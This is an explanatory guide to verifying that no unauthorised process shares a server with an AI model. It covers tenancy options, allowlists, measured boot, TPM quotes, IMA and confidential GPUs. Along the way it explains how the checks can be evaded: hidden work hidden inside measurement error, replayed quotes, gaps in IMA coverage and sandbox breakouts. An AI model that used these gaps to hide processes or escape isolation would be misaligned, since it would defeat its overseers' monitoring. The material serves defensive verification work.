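# Verifying that no unauthorised process shares a compute node with an AI model

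## What the isolation claim says and what can share a node

A server that runs a large AI model can run hundreds of programs at once. When an operator calls a deployment *isolated*, people usually take this to mean that the model cannot reach the internet and that strangers cannot reach the model over a network. The operator is also promising that nothing runs on the server except the *declared workload*, the work the operator states it is running. This promise matters because a second program on the same server may be able to copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), read what users type, carry messages to or from the model, or occupy expensive chips with work that nobody approved.

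The *prover*, usually the operator, claims that no unauthorised process shares a node with the AI model, and the *verifier* checks that claim. A *node* is one server, with its processors, accelerators, memory, network cards and management controller. Two workloads are *co-located* if they run on the same node or the same accelerator.

### The parts of a node

A *process* is a running program together with the memory it holds. It is *resident* for as long as it holds that memory, even when idle, so a program that stays in memory but runs only once a week shares the node all week. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, divides processor time and memory among processes and keeps the record of which ones exist. The ordinary tools for listing processes all read that record, so their output is reliable only if the kernel is.

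Operators can isolate processes from each other with containers or virtual machines. A *container* is a group of processes to which the kernel presents a separate set of files, network connections and other processes. All containers on a machine normally share one kernel, and barriers of this kind have failed in practice. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. The *hypervisor* is the software that runs beneath the virtual machines and divides the physical machine between them. A program inside one virtual machine has no ordinary way to list what runs in another.

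The rest of the node is hardware, much of which also runs software. *Accelerators*, here graphics processors (GPUs), do the model's arithmetic using their own memory. *Network cards* move data between the node and other machines, and some contain general-purpose processors. *Firmware* is the software stored inside a component to make it work. The *management controller* is a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to start, stop and repair the server remotely.

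NVIDIA's DGX B200 server, for example, has eight GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory between them, two processors with 56 cores each, 2 TB of system memory, ten drives and eight network cards for traffic to other servers. Two more cards, called BlueField-3, connect it to storage and management networks, and its management controller has its own network port. The server comes with a version of Linux, two monitoring packages, a container engine and a service that caches data on the drives. An *allowlist*, the list of programs permitted on the node, each identified by more than its name, must include these programs before anyone loads a model.

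| Place on the example server | Code that can run there | In the operating system's process list? |
|---|---|---|
| Two processors | The software that serves the model, monitoring services, containers | Yes |
| Kernel | Drivers for GPUs and network cards | Partly: kernel threads appear, driver code as such does not |
| Hypervisor, if the operator installs one | The hypervisor itself and other virtual machines | Not from inside a virtual machine |
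| Motherboard firmware | Start-up code, some of which remains available afterwards | No |
| Eight GPUs | Work launched by processes on the main processors; GPU firmware | The launching process appears, the firmware does not |
| Switches that connect the components | Firmware | No |
| Eight ordinary network cards | Firmware | No |
| Two BlueField-3 cards | Firmware and, in one mode of use, a whole operating system | No |
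| Management controller, and a second controller on the GPU tray | Management software, including a web interface and a remote console | No |
| Drives, power supplies, security chips | Firmware | No |

Some of these rows leave out a lot of detail. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* gives version numbers for more than a dozen kinds of component, and lists three for one make of power supply. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, for the successor machine, also covers network cards, drives and the security chip. The BlueField-3 row depends on a setting. In the arrangement that NVIDIA's *Core Components* describes, these cards run in a mode that makes them act as plain network cards, so a verifier would want to confirm the mode as well as the model number.

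Restarting the operating system does not clear all of this. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, the way an administrator activates new firmware depends on the part. The management controller needs its own reset command, the start-up firmware and the GPU tray need the server to be power-cycled, and certain security and logic chips need every power supply to be unplugged. The management controller is the most independent of these parts, and it remains available even when fewer than three of the six power supplies work and the server cannot start.

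### Three strengths of the claim

"Nothing else runs on this node" can mean at least three things, and operators do not always specify which.

The weakest version, a *clean list*, means that the kernel reports no unlisted processes when queried. A *clean node* is a much stronger claim, that no unlisted code is resident anywhere, in any row of the table. *Full isolation* means that nothing else can observe or influence the model. This rules out interference by permitted programs as well as unlisted ones, and leaks through shared hardware, whether accidental (a *side channel*) or deliberate (a *covert channel*).

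Strictly, full isolation does not imply a clean node, because an unlisted program could in theory run there perfectly isolated from the model. On real hardware that program would still draw power and use memory bandwidth, so it is reasonable in practice to treat full isolation as the stronger claim.

Suppose a cloud provider splits the example server into two virtual machines with four GPUs each and rents them to two customers. The first customer lists the processes in its half and finds that all of them are on its allowlist. The list is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. But the second customer is training a model in the other half, so unlisted code is resident on the node. If the halves share processor caches and the path to storage, each customer's work can also change the other's timing. Neither of the stronger claims is then true, even though the first customer's list is clean.

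Even when one customer has the whole server and every piece of firmware matches the allowlist, the node is not fully isolated if its management controller offers a remote console, as the manufacturer designed it to. Anyone with the right password can watch the server's screen, type on its keyboard or switch the server off. Because this requires no unauthorised program, a longer allowlist cannot establish full isolation.

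Common security guidance mostly concerns the barriers between a model and other software. For the phase in which deployed models serve users, *Baseline Security Controls*, from the research organisation RAND, recommends network isolation, sandboxing (confining a program to a restricted environment), checks on the configuration and behaviour of containers, and confidential computing. Confidential computing relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-protected region that other software on the machine, including the hypervisor, is meant to be unable to read or alter. None of the controls in RAND's tables for this phase requires evidence of what else is running on the server. This is defensible if the barriers hold, because a process that can neither observe nor affect the model does little harm. But an operator who follows the guidance has not shown that the node is clean.

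### Four verifiers

How much of the table a verifier can inspect depends on who owns the machine. Each check also has a *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the check's result to be trustworthy.

An operator that runs on its own hardware can inspect it most thoroughly. It can list processes, query the management controller, read firmware versions, open the case and measure the current in the power cables. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a cluster of such servers that the customer owns and manages, either in its own data centre or in a commercial one. In a commercial data centre, staff from other organisations may also come near the machines. The operator's trusted computing base still includes its own administrators and the manufacturer, because the operator can read a firmware version number without knowing what the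 firmware does.

A tenant on rented hardware can inspect much less. In a virtual machine, the tenant can inspect its own kernel and little below it. Renting the entire server removes other tenants and perhaps the hypervisor, but the provider normally keeps control of the management controller so that it can reclaim the server later. For the layers it cannot inspect, the tenant must trust the provider or rely on *remote attestation*, a signed report of *measurements* (cryptographic hashes of software, taken before the software runs) that a remote verifier can check.

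A developer whose model runs at a customer's site has a different worry, because the people with physical access to the hardware may be the ones who want to copy the model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, discuss an international version, in which a developer's model runs on devices that another state controls. The other state gets private use of the model, and the developer wants confidence that nobody there can alter it, pass it on or strip out its safeguards. They propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly designed processor that can observe what goes in and out and sign statements about it. This is a design proposal, and they expect early versions may have to compromise on security. Without something of this kind, the developer's evidence comes from a machine that only the machine's owner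 can physically access.

Verification is hardest for an inspector who distrusts the operator. The operator usually distrusts the inspector too, and does not want to hand over its weights and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers certificates that the hardware would issue for each workload. An operator could hide or delete some of them. A malicious chip could communicate without logging it, and a malicious processor could send unlogged instructions to an accelerator that is working correctly, so certifying only the accelerators may not be enough. The inspector needs evidence that the operator could not have rewritten, and very little in the table produces it by default.

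### Showing that something is absent

A single unauthorised process refutes the isolation claim. Clean inspections cannot prove it, however many there are, because an inspector can miss a process by looking in the wrong place or with the wrong instrument.

A search for unauthorised processes can miss any that don't resemble what it is designed to find, and a capable adversary will try to run one that doesn't. A verifier can test the search by planting a *positive control*, a known unauthorised workload, to see whether the monitor reports it. If it does, the monitor works on that workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which tests monitors based on the electric current that GPUs draw, warns that a monitor that flags a control can still miss other hidden work.

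The verifier can instead account for all capacity, by adding up everything the machine verifiably did and checking whether there was room for anything more. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. To show that it has not trained a model above some size, a developer would prove what all of its workloads were and that together they used the total capacity of its data centres. In their design, the sealed processors could also confirm that a chip had been idle or offline, so idle time would count as explained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same idea as a registry of chip activity, which the verifier checks until too few unchecked chip-hours remain for a violation.

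The arithmetic is simple. If $C$ is the capacity of the node over some period, $D$ the part that the verifier has confirmed as declared work or idle time, and $e$ the largest amount by which $D$ may overstate the truth, then the hidden work $H$ satisfies

$$H \le C - D + e.$$

The example server offers 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours a day. Suppose the verifier confirms 185 of them, with a possible error of 3% of capacity, or about 5.8 GPU-hours. Adding that error to the 7 unconfirmed GPU-hours leaves room for up to 12.8 GPU-hours of hidden work, more than half a day on one GPU. A more accurate measurement lowers this bound, but it stays above zero as long as there is any measurement error.

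The hard part is confirming $D$. One method is to re-run a sample of the declared work and compare the results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, citing Kimpson and colleagues, notes that a bound on hidden computation derived from power draw tightens sharply once the verifier can re-run work this way. But re-running needs a data centre that both sides trust with the operator's secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Another gap, which Petrie and colleagues mention, is that an operator might do extra computation elsewhere and bring in the result disguised as ordinary training data. They think this is likely solvable but do not claim to have solved it.

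Compute accounting also targets a larger scale of use than the isolation claim does. It was developed for large training runs, and the relevant goal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to rule out large-scale undeclared use. The isolation claim covers unauthorised processes of any size. A program that copies users' messages needs almost no GPU time, so its use would fall within the error term of the calculation above. If it occupied 100 MB, it would take up 0.005% of the server's system memory.

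To exclude something that small by accounting, the verifier has to account for memory instead of computation, by filling all of it with data the verifier chose so that no room is left. A *proof of secure erasure* works this way, but it assumes that the machine gets no outside help while it responds. For a node in daily use, a verifier will probably account for the large things and search for the small ones.

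### Where published arguments assume isolation

Arguments for the safety of AI systems often take isolation as a premise. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The paper's isolation argument is that the AI system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels, because the deployment restricts it, and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through those channels. The paper's example is an "air gapped" system that can interact only with a few trusted developers.

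Clymer and colleagues rate the isolation argument strong for practicality and for the confidence it could give. They rate its scalability "weak" in the summary and "moderate" in the explanation beneath, because most cognitive work requires contact with the world. An undeclared process matters to the argument's first step because it may be an unintended channel. Even if a model has no network connection, its output can reach people other than its trusted developers if another program on the node can read that output and has a connection. In the framework, developers justify claims about the deployment setting before they assess how the AI might behave, and evidence about the node would belong at that stage.

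*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) states the isolation assumption precisely enough to test. It proposes that an AI agent should attach a machine-checkable proof to every action it requests. A program called the Airlock carries out an action only after checking that it respects an agreed contract. The paper proves that the contract's protections hold for every agent, including a malicious one, if seven assumptions are true. Assumption A7 is that the agent is isolated.

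Under A7 the agent acts on the system only through requests that the Airlock selects. Nothing else it does may change the outside world, the contract's records or a running routine, whether through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other processes. Each routine receives only the input fixed at the start of the call, and what happens during the call must not depend on the agent's computation or internal state.

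An appendix puts the first of these requirements in terms of single steps. It describes the whole situation as $c = (w, s, r, u, a)$: the world, the contract's records, the running routine, the host and the agent. The protected part is $\kappa_R(c) = (w, s, r)$. Whenever a step by the agent turns $c$ into $c'$, isolation requires

$$\kappa_R(c') = \kappa_R(c).$$

Ciliberto and colleagues write that the usual way to meet A7 is to run the agent in a container or a lightweight virtual machine. The agent has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. Its only network route, if the contract allows one, is to the company that supplies the model.

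In the paper, "the agent" means every process that runs for it, so one helper process outside the container is enough to break the assumption. One of the paper's examples is a travel contract with a budget of 2,000 euros, which a helper that can make payments directly could overspend. If the Airlock's records do not change when this happens, they are wrong, even though every proof the Airlock accepted was correct. If the records do show the overspending, the result depends on the contract's model of what can happen during a call. If the model left this event out, the proofs relied on a false model. If the model included it, no proof can succeed, because any call might end in a breach, so all the agent's requests would fail and the trip would never be booked.

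A7 allows other programs to run on the host, provided that the contract's models cover their effects. An undeclared process that reads the agent's memory and acts on what it finds would violate A7, because events in the world would then depend on the agent's internal state. A process that does not read the agent's memory but swaps the input of a call after the Airlock has checked the proof would leave A7 intact and violate A4, the assumption that the Airlock executes exactly what it checked. A verifier who finds an unlisted process on the node therefore has to work out on whose behalf it runs and what it can reach before saying which assumption has failed.

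## Reserving the node and declaring what may run on it

A model's operator can make the isolation claim much easier to check by deciding, before the model starts, who else may use the node and which programs will run there. The first decision sets the node's *tenancy*, meaning whether it has one user or several and who controls the layers beneath them. The second produces the allowlist.

### Who else may use the node

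Many clusters share nodes between jobs, because running one small job on a whole server wastes money. The *scheduler*, the program that assigns jobs to machines, puts a new job wherever enough processors, memory and GPUs are free. An operator who shares nodes this way cannot claim that the model has a node to itself, and can at best identify the other jobs running there.

With exclusive scheduling, the scheduler keeps other jobs off the node. In Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, a user can request this by adding `--exclusive` to a job, or an administrator can set it for a group of nodes. One variant of the option still admits other jobs from the same user, so a verifier needs to see the exact setting. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, has no single setting for this. An administrator gives the node a *taint* and a label. The taint keeps off any *pod*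 (a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together) without a matching exemption, and the label steers the model's own pods to the node. Solace's *Sandbox Pod Runtimes*, a vendor's installation guide, uses both to steer sandboxed pods, and Amazon Web Services' *Agent sandbox* gives such pods a separate pool of nodes.

An ordinary taint keeps new pods off a node but leaves running ones in place. Kubernetes also has a stricter kind that evicts running pods. Networking and monitoring agents are usually exempt from every taint because administrators want them on every node. Neither Slurm nor Kubernetes controls programs that it did not start. An administrator can log in and run something, and a process from the previous job can keep running if the clean-up fails.

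Cloud customers can also rent a *dedicated host*, a physical server that the provider reserves for one customer. This removes other customers' virtual machines but leaves the provider's hypervisor. A *bare metal* rental removes the hypervisor as well. AWS can offer this because its servers use the Nitro System, in which separate cards handle control, storage and networking, and a security chip protects the firmware. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes an interview in which Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, calls these cards "actually different computers" in the same enclosure. A bare metal customer therefore still shares the enclosure with computers that run AWS's code.

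| Tenancy | What it excludes | What it leaves in place | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared node | Nothing | Other jobs and everything below | Little |
| Exclusive scheduling | Other jobs that the scheduler would place | Cluster agents, administrators' logins, leftovers from earlier jobs | Whatever the job does not use |
| Dedicated host | Other customers' virtual machines | Hypervisor, provider's hardware, the customer's own other virtual machines | Whatever the customer does not fill |
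| Bare metal | Other customers and the hypervisor | Provider's hardware and firmware | The same, plus long restarts |

According to AWS's *Instances built on the Amazon Nitro System*, starting a bare metal rental boots the whole server and checks its hardware and firmware, which can take 20 minutes. On a server with eight GPUs, a 20-minute start would take up about 2.7 GPU-hours.

Idle GPUs usually waste far more compute than restarts do. Reserving the example server for a model that uses all eight GPUs wastes almost nothing. A model that needs two leaves six idle, which wastes 144 GPU-hours a day. The verifier also has to confirm that those six were idle, because compute accounting treats unconfirmed hours as time when hidden work could have run. The operator can avoid most of this by running four copies of the same model, which fills the node without adding a new program to the allowlist.

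### Containers, microVMs and full virtual machines

If other software has to share the node, the operator must choose how to isolate it. Containers add the least overhead because they need no second operating system, but a flaw in the kernel they share can expose them all. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes two ways to protect that kernel. One is gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the requests a container would otherwise make to the real kernel. The other is a *microVM*, a virtual machine reduced to what a single workload needs.

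Firecracker is an open-source program that can run microVMs with little overhead. Its developers state that a microVM boots in under 125 milliseconds, uses less than 5 MiB of extra memory and has only five emulated devices, so one server can hold thousands. A full virtual machine takes longer to boot and uses more memory because it emulates more hardware and usually starts a general-purpose operating system.

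GPUs complicate the choice. Northflank's *GPU sandboxes* explains that Firecracker leaves out *GPU passthrough*, the direct assignment of a physical GPU to a virtual machine, to limit the amount of code exposed to attack. Northflank sells sandboxes based on Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs each workload in a lightweight virtual machine and supports GPUs. An NVIDIA director describes that support as full in the OpenInfra Foundation's *Kata Containers 4.0 Cements the Project's Role as the Open Source Standard* (2026). Commercial support is less complete. Red Hat's *Discover*, which covers Red Hat's own version of the technology, lists its use with NVIDIA's H100 GPU as a preview on bare metal and on Microsoft's cloud, and shows no support for it on AWS or Google Cloud.

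A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container, but it makes the node harder to inspect. The host's kernel lists every process in every container. It lists a Firecracker microVM as one process and has no record of the programs inside. Moving a neighbour from a container into a microVM is therefore worthwhile for full isolation, but not for the clean node claim unless the operator can identify the microVM's contents some other way.

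The barrier can also fail. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that in October 2026 a security researcher showed that a flaw in the host's Linux kernel could let a program inside a Firecracker microVM take control of the host, though AWS said its main services were unaffected. A verifier who relies on microVMs should include the host's kernel in the trusted computing base and ask for its version.

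### Nitro Sandboxes

AWS launched a new boundary of this kind, Nitro Sandboxes, on 9 November 2026, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). A customer who rents a virtual machine from AWS can use it to give each pod, or other small workload, a microVM with its own kernel. The customer changes one field in the pod's configuration and pays only the usual charges. The rented machine, called the parent, launches the sandbox and supplies its processors and memory. Vaughan-Nichols explains that the sandbox runs alongside the parent rather than inside it, and that AWS's hypervisor separates the two directly.

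In *isolated* mode, the sandbox protects the parent and its other workloads from the code inside the sandbox. *Confidential* mode also protects that code from the parent's administrators. The customer can set AWS's key service to release decryption keys only after remote attestation confirms which code the sandbox is running.

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) summarises several limits from AWS's documentation. Sandboxes have no GPU passthrough, and each virtual processor supports at most five of them. Customers get half the compute on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. Cross adds that a sandbox does not stop the code inside from making outbound network connections, which customers must restrict separately.

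A sandbox without GPU passthrough cannot run a model that needs a GPU, but it can run the code that an AI agent writes while the model runs elsewhere. AWS documents this arrangement for a related product in *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*, where the agent's tool calls run in a microVM that the customer controls and Anthropic hosts the model. For an operator with its own GPU node, such sandboxes are probably most useful for moving agent-written code to another machine, because an allowlist cannot include a program that the model has not written yet.

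In confidential mode, the parent's administrators cannot see what runs inside the sandbox. If the sandbox shares a server with something the verifier cares about, the allowlist therefore has to identify the sandbox by its attested measurement instead of listing what runs in it. Nitro Enclaves, an older AWS feature, has a similar purpose, but according to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, it does not support the p6-b200 family, which has the same type of GPU as the example server.

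### Sharing a GPU

Operators face the same choice inside each accelerator. With *time-slicing*, several jobs take turns on one GPU. This wastes the least capacity but separates the jobs least, since one job can use up memory that another needs. *Partitioning* divides the chip in hardware. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU, allows up to seven partitions, each with its own processing units and memory, though they share the chip's power supply and its link to the rest of the server. The partitions come in fixed sizes, so a job slightly too large for one size needs the next size up and leaves much of it unused.

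The third option is to give a whole GPU to one job. Daytona, which sells sandboxes of this kind, argues that sharing a GPU weakens the boundary between its users. The argument is sound, though Daytona has a commercial reason to make it. How much memory goes unused depends heavily on the model. A model that needs 20 GB would leave 160 GB empty on one of the example server's 180 GB GPUs.

Exclusive use of a GPU does not give a customer exclusive use of the node. Eight customers with one whole GPU each still share the main processors, the system memory and the network cards. An operator who wants to claim that no unauthorised process shares the node can reserve the whole server for one job. That job has no reason to share its GPUs with strangers through time-slicing or partitioning, so the operator can leave both features off, which gives the verifier two fewer settings to interpret.

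### Building the allowlist

Suppose the operator reserves the example server for one model and manages it with Kubernetes. The process list will still include many legitimate programs besides the model-serving software.

Kubernetes has an agent on every node, the kubelet, which starts and stops pods through a container engine. Network plug-ins often add another agent. NVIDIA's persistence *daemon* (a program that runs in the background) keeps the GPUs ready when no job is using them, and NVIDIA's Fabric Manager configures the switches that let the eight GPUs exchange data. Another daemon collects GPU health data, and a *metrics exporter* publishes the readings for a monitoring system elsewhere to fetch. The server's own management software checks the hardware and can bundle logs for NVIDIA's support staff. The node usually also runs services for remote login, clock synchronisation and logging.

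Some of these programs look suspicious even when they are working correctly. GPU diagnostics can put a heavy load on all eight GPUs while the model is idle, so the allowlist should state when they may run. On AWS, a node prepared for enclaves also runs a service that reserves processors and memory for them at start-up. The example configuration in Kubernetes' *AWS Nitro Enclaves* reserves two processors and 768 MiB of memory. A verifier who didn't know about the service might struggle to explain that reservation.

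An operator can shorten the list of what may run on a node by moving work off it. AWS now reports readings for each GPU every minute without an agent on the machine, so a tenant may no longer need an exporter. The tenant must then trust AWS for those readings.

Each entry needs a hash of the program file as well as a name, because a program can choose what name it shows. The hash identifies the file's exact contents, but an interpreter such as Python uses the same program file whatever script it runs. Entries for interpreters should also include the script's hash and the command-line arguments.

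The *signer* is the organisation whose cryptographic signature covers the file. Linux distributions usually sign packages instead of individual programs, so the verifier traces the file to its package. Checking the signer helps when an update changes the file's hash, but is too broad on its own because one key may be used to sign thousands of packages, including tools for copying files across a network.

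The other fields describe how the program is running. The *parent process* is the one that started it. A metrics exporter started by the container engine is routine, but the same exporter started from someone's login session needs an explanation. If the parent exits, the kernel assigns the child to another process, often the first one on the system, and the record no longer shows the original parent. The *control group* can still help then. It is a set of processes whose resource use the kernel counts and limits together, and a new process normally joins its parent's group and stays there after the parent exits. Service managers and container engines create a group for each service or container, so the group usually shows which one a process belongs to. The *user* is the account the process runs under, which largely determines the files it can read. A sufficiently privileged program can alter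 some of these fields, so they are most useful when they agree.

Some code needs an entry even though it never appears as an ordinary process, or does so only briefly:

- Kernel modules, such as the GPU and network drivers, run inside the kernel with its full privileges.
- Scheduled jobs may run for ten seconds at three in the morning. A check at noon will miss them, so the allowlist must cover the schedule as well as the programs.
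- *eBPF programs* are small programs that the kernel runs when some event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet. Networking and monitoring software uses them widely, and they can stay loaded after the process that installed them has gone. The kernel gives each one a short fingerprint of its instructions, which the allowlist can record.

### Keeping the list short and current

Installing less software is the surest way to shorten the list of permitted programs. A general-purpose Linux system includes a shell, a package manager and services that a model server never uses. Some operating systems made for containers leave most of these out. Talos Linux, for instance, has no shell or remote login, and administrators control it through an API.

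Minimal systems often keep their core files on a read-only image. If the kernel also checks each block of the image against a known hash as it reads it, a single value is enough to verify every file in the image. The node still needs writable space for logs, temporary files and downloaded containers, and programs can run from that space unless the operator forbids it. Minimal systems can also be awkward on GPU servers, which need drivers that match the kernel. The server's manufacturer may also expect customers who ask for help to have its diagnostic tools installed.

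The operator should build the allowlist from the records of how it made the image. If it instead approved everything found on a running node, it would also approve any unauthorised program already there.

Updates make the list out of date. A new GPU driver changes the hashes of the driver modules and several daemons, and a new kernel normally requires new builds of all its modules. Delaying updates is a poor solution, because fixing the Linux kernel flaw described above required operators who ran their own hosts to install a new kernel and restart. During an update, a running daemon may keep using the old version of its file after the new one has replaced it on disk. Both hashes are legitimate for a few hours, so each needs an expiry date. If the operator does not maintain these dates, every update will cause false alarms, and staff will be tempted to loosen the rules until the alarms stop.

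### A worked entry

The table shows an invented allowlist entry for the metrics exporter, next to a second process that an inspector finds under the same name.

| Field | Allowlist entry | Process found |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `dcgm-exporter` | `dcgm-exporter` |
| File hash | 7c1e…e04b | 7c1e…e04b |
| Signer | NVIDIA, through the container image | None for this copy |
| Parent process | Container engine's helper | A shell |
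| User | root | An engineer's account |
| Control group | The `gpu-metrics` pod | A login session |
| Arguments | Publish on port 9400 | Publish on port 9401 |
| Valid until | Next image release | – |

The name of a pod's control group contains an identifier that changes whenever Kubernetes recreates the pod. The entry therefore names the pod, and the verifier looks up the current identifier in Kubernetes' records. Tools that compare running processes with the list can do this lookup automatically.

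The matching hash shows that the second process is a genuine copy of NVIDIA's program, so an allowlist of names and hashes alone would have passed it. The parent, user and control group show that someone started it by hand, outside the container where it belongs. Most likely, an engineer was testing the exporter and forgot to stop it. The process is still unauthorised, and it publishes readings about the model's activity on a port that nobody declared. The operator should stop it or, if the engineer still needs it, add a second entry with an owner and an expiry date.

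## Proving what software the node loaded

The file hash in an allowlist entry helps a verifier only if trustworthy software computed it. Anyone who replaces the kernel can make the new one report the expected hash for every file on the node. The verifier therefore needs evidence about the kernel, about the program that loaded the kernel, and so on back to the first code that ran when the server powered on. *Secure boot* blocks unapproved software along this chain, while *measured boot* only records what was loaded, so that a remote verifier can check it.

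### Secure boot and measured boot

When a server starts, the motherboard's firmware runs first and loads a small program called the boot loader. The boot loader loads the kernel, and the kernel starts everything else.

With secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next stage before running it. The firmware stores a list of public keys it accepts, and a list of programs it must refuse even if one of those keys signed them. The boot loader checks the kernel in the same way, and the kernel can check its own modules.

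Secure boot is a loose filter because the keys an ordinary server accepts cover many versions of several operating systems, some with known flaws. An administrator can also usually add keys or turn the checks off. Secure boot produces no evidence by itself, so a remote verifier cannot tell a server that checked every signature from one that checked none.

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a security chip, usually a *trusted platform module* (TPM). The TPM has a small set of registers for these hashes. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a start-up register. It can only ask the chip to *extend* the register:

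$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $r$ is the register's value, $m$ is the measurement of the next component, $\|$ joins the two end to end, and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256. Only a restart returns the register to its starting value.

A toy hash could join the old value and the measurement, each written as two digits, into a four-digit number and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. In this example, the boot loader's measurement is 23, the kernel's is 58 and the start-up disk image's is 44. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 23 gives 0023, which leaves 23. Then 2358 leaves 30, and 3044 leaves 37. A verifier who knows the three approved components expects the register to hold 37.

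| What the server loads | Register after each step | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader (23), kernel (58), disk image (44) | 23, 30, 37 | 37 |
| The same, but with an altered kernel (61) | 23, 33, 46 | 46 |
| The same as the first row, plus an extra driver (15) after the kernel | 23, 30, 8, 68 | 68 |

The disk image loads last in every row, but the final value still reflects the earlier change. An attacker could cheat the toy version by loading one more component, with a measurement of 93, after the altered kernel has brought the register to 46, which would bring it back to 37. SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a component that produces a chosen one.

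A malicious boot loader cannot keep its own hash out of the register, because the firmware records the hash before the boot loader runs. It can misreport whatever it loads next, but the chip already holds its hash as evidence against it.

Nothing measures the first code in the chain, so the verifier has to trust it. The chain also covers only the start-up of the main processors. The registers hold measurements of the firmware in the management controller, network cards and drives only if the server's designers arranged for it, so many of the places in the table where code can run may remain unchecked.

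### Quotes, nonces and event logs

To convince a distant verifier, the TPM signs a *quote*, a statement of its register values, with a private key that never leaves the chip. The exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values.
3. The server returns the quote, the certificates for the signing key and the *event log*, a list of everything that the boot stages measured.
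4. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer, that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier recomputes the register values from the event log and compares each entry with its list of approved software.

Without the nonce, an operator could save a good quote, load different software and then present the saved quote. The nonce has to come from the verifier, because a machine that picks its own can prepare its evidence in advance (Sardar, 2026, *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, a draft for an internet standards body).

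A fresh quote describes what has loaded since the last restart, and the operator could restart the server into other software as soon as the verifier disconnects. The verifier can detect such a restart from a later quote, because TPM quotes include a count of restarts. If two quotes taken an hour apart show the same count and the same start-up registers, the server has not restarted between them.

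The verifier needs the event log because a register value identifies only a whole sequence. If the verifier expected 37 and got 68, it could not tell from the number which component is new. The log is stored in ordinary memory, where a privileged program could edit it, but a log with an edited hash would no longer reproduce the signed register value. The readable labels beside the hashes are not always protected in this way, so a careful verifier matches on the hashes.

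### Files that load after start-up

Measured boot normally ends once the kernel is running. Linux can continue the record with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files before programs run or read them. The administrator sets a policy for which files it covers, typically programs, shared libraries and kernel modules. IMA adds each new hash and file path to a list and extends a TPM register with the entry. In a stricter mode, it also refuses to open files that lack an approved hash or signature.

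The verifier can compare this list with the allowlist. Because IMA keeps a history, the list includes even a scheduled job that ran for ten seconds, but it does not show whether a program is still running. Services start in parallel and their order changes from one restart to the next, so the verifier cannot predict the final register value and has to work through the log entry by entry.

IMA has gaps that an intruder could use. It hashes files, so the list omits code that a program downloads and runs from memory. IMA also misses Python scripts unless its policy covers file reads as well as program starts, because the interpreter reads a script as a file. The list's usual format omits the user and the parent process, so the engineer's stray copy of the metrics exporter would appear as a familiar hash, perhaps at an unfamiliar path. If an attacker takes over the running kernel, IMA may record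 nothing further, although the earlier entries stay in the register.

### Confidential virtual machines

This gives little assurance to a tenant in an ordinary virtual machine. The hypervisor may offer an emulated TPM, but the provider then controls the evidence. In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor protects and measures the guest. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

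*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how confidential virtual machines protect a guest's memory. Each machine has its own temporary key, which hardware in the memory controller uses to encrypt whatever the guest writes to its private memory. The design treats the hypervisor, the provider's administrators and all attached devices as untrusted. A disk or network card cannot read the guest's private memory, so the guest encrypts outgoing data and copies it to a shared buffer for the device to collect.

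When the host starts the guest, the processor hashes the guest's initial contents. This *launch measurement* goes into a report that the processor signs on request. The guest can add a short value to the report, such as the verifier's nonce, before the processor signs it. TDX also gives the guest a few registers that it can extend while it runs, like those of a TPM. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so its guests need a virtual TPM that runs inside the protected memory.

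### Confidential computing on GPUs

A protected processor is of limited use if the model's weights sit in an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its H100 GPU, part of the Hopper generation, and extended it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 GPUs in the example server. The GPU feature requires a confidential virtual machine that controls the GPU.

NVIDIA publishes little about the design. Gu, Valdez and their co-authors, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, pieced much of it together from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted messages between the software and the chip. Combining their account with the usual way of releasing keys gives roughly this order:

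1. The main processor measures the confidential virtual machine and starts it.
2. A security processor on the GPU starts and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that the driver sends.
3. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive session keys for their traffic.
4. The GPU signs an attestation report. Its signing key comes from an identity that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture.
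5. The verifier checks the GPU's report and the processor's report together.
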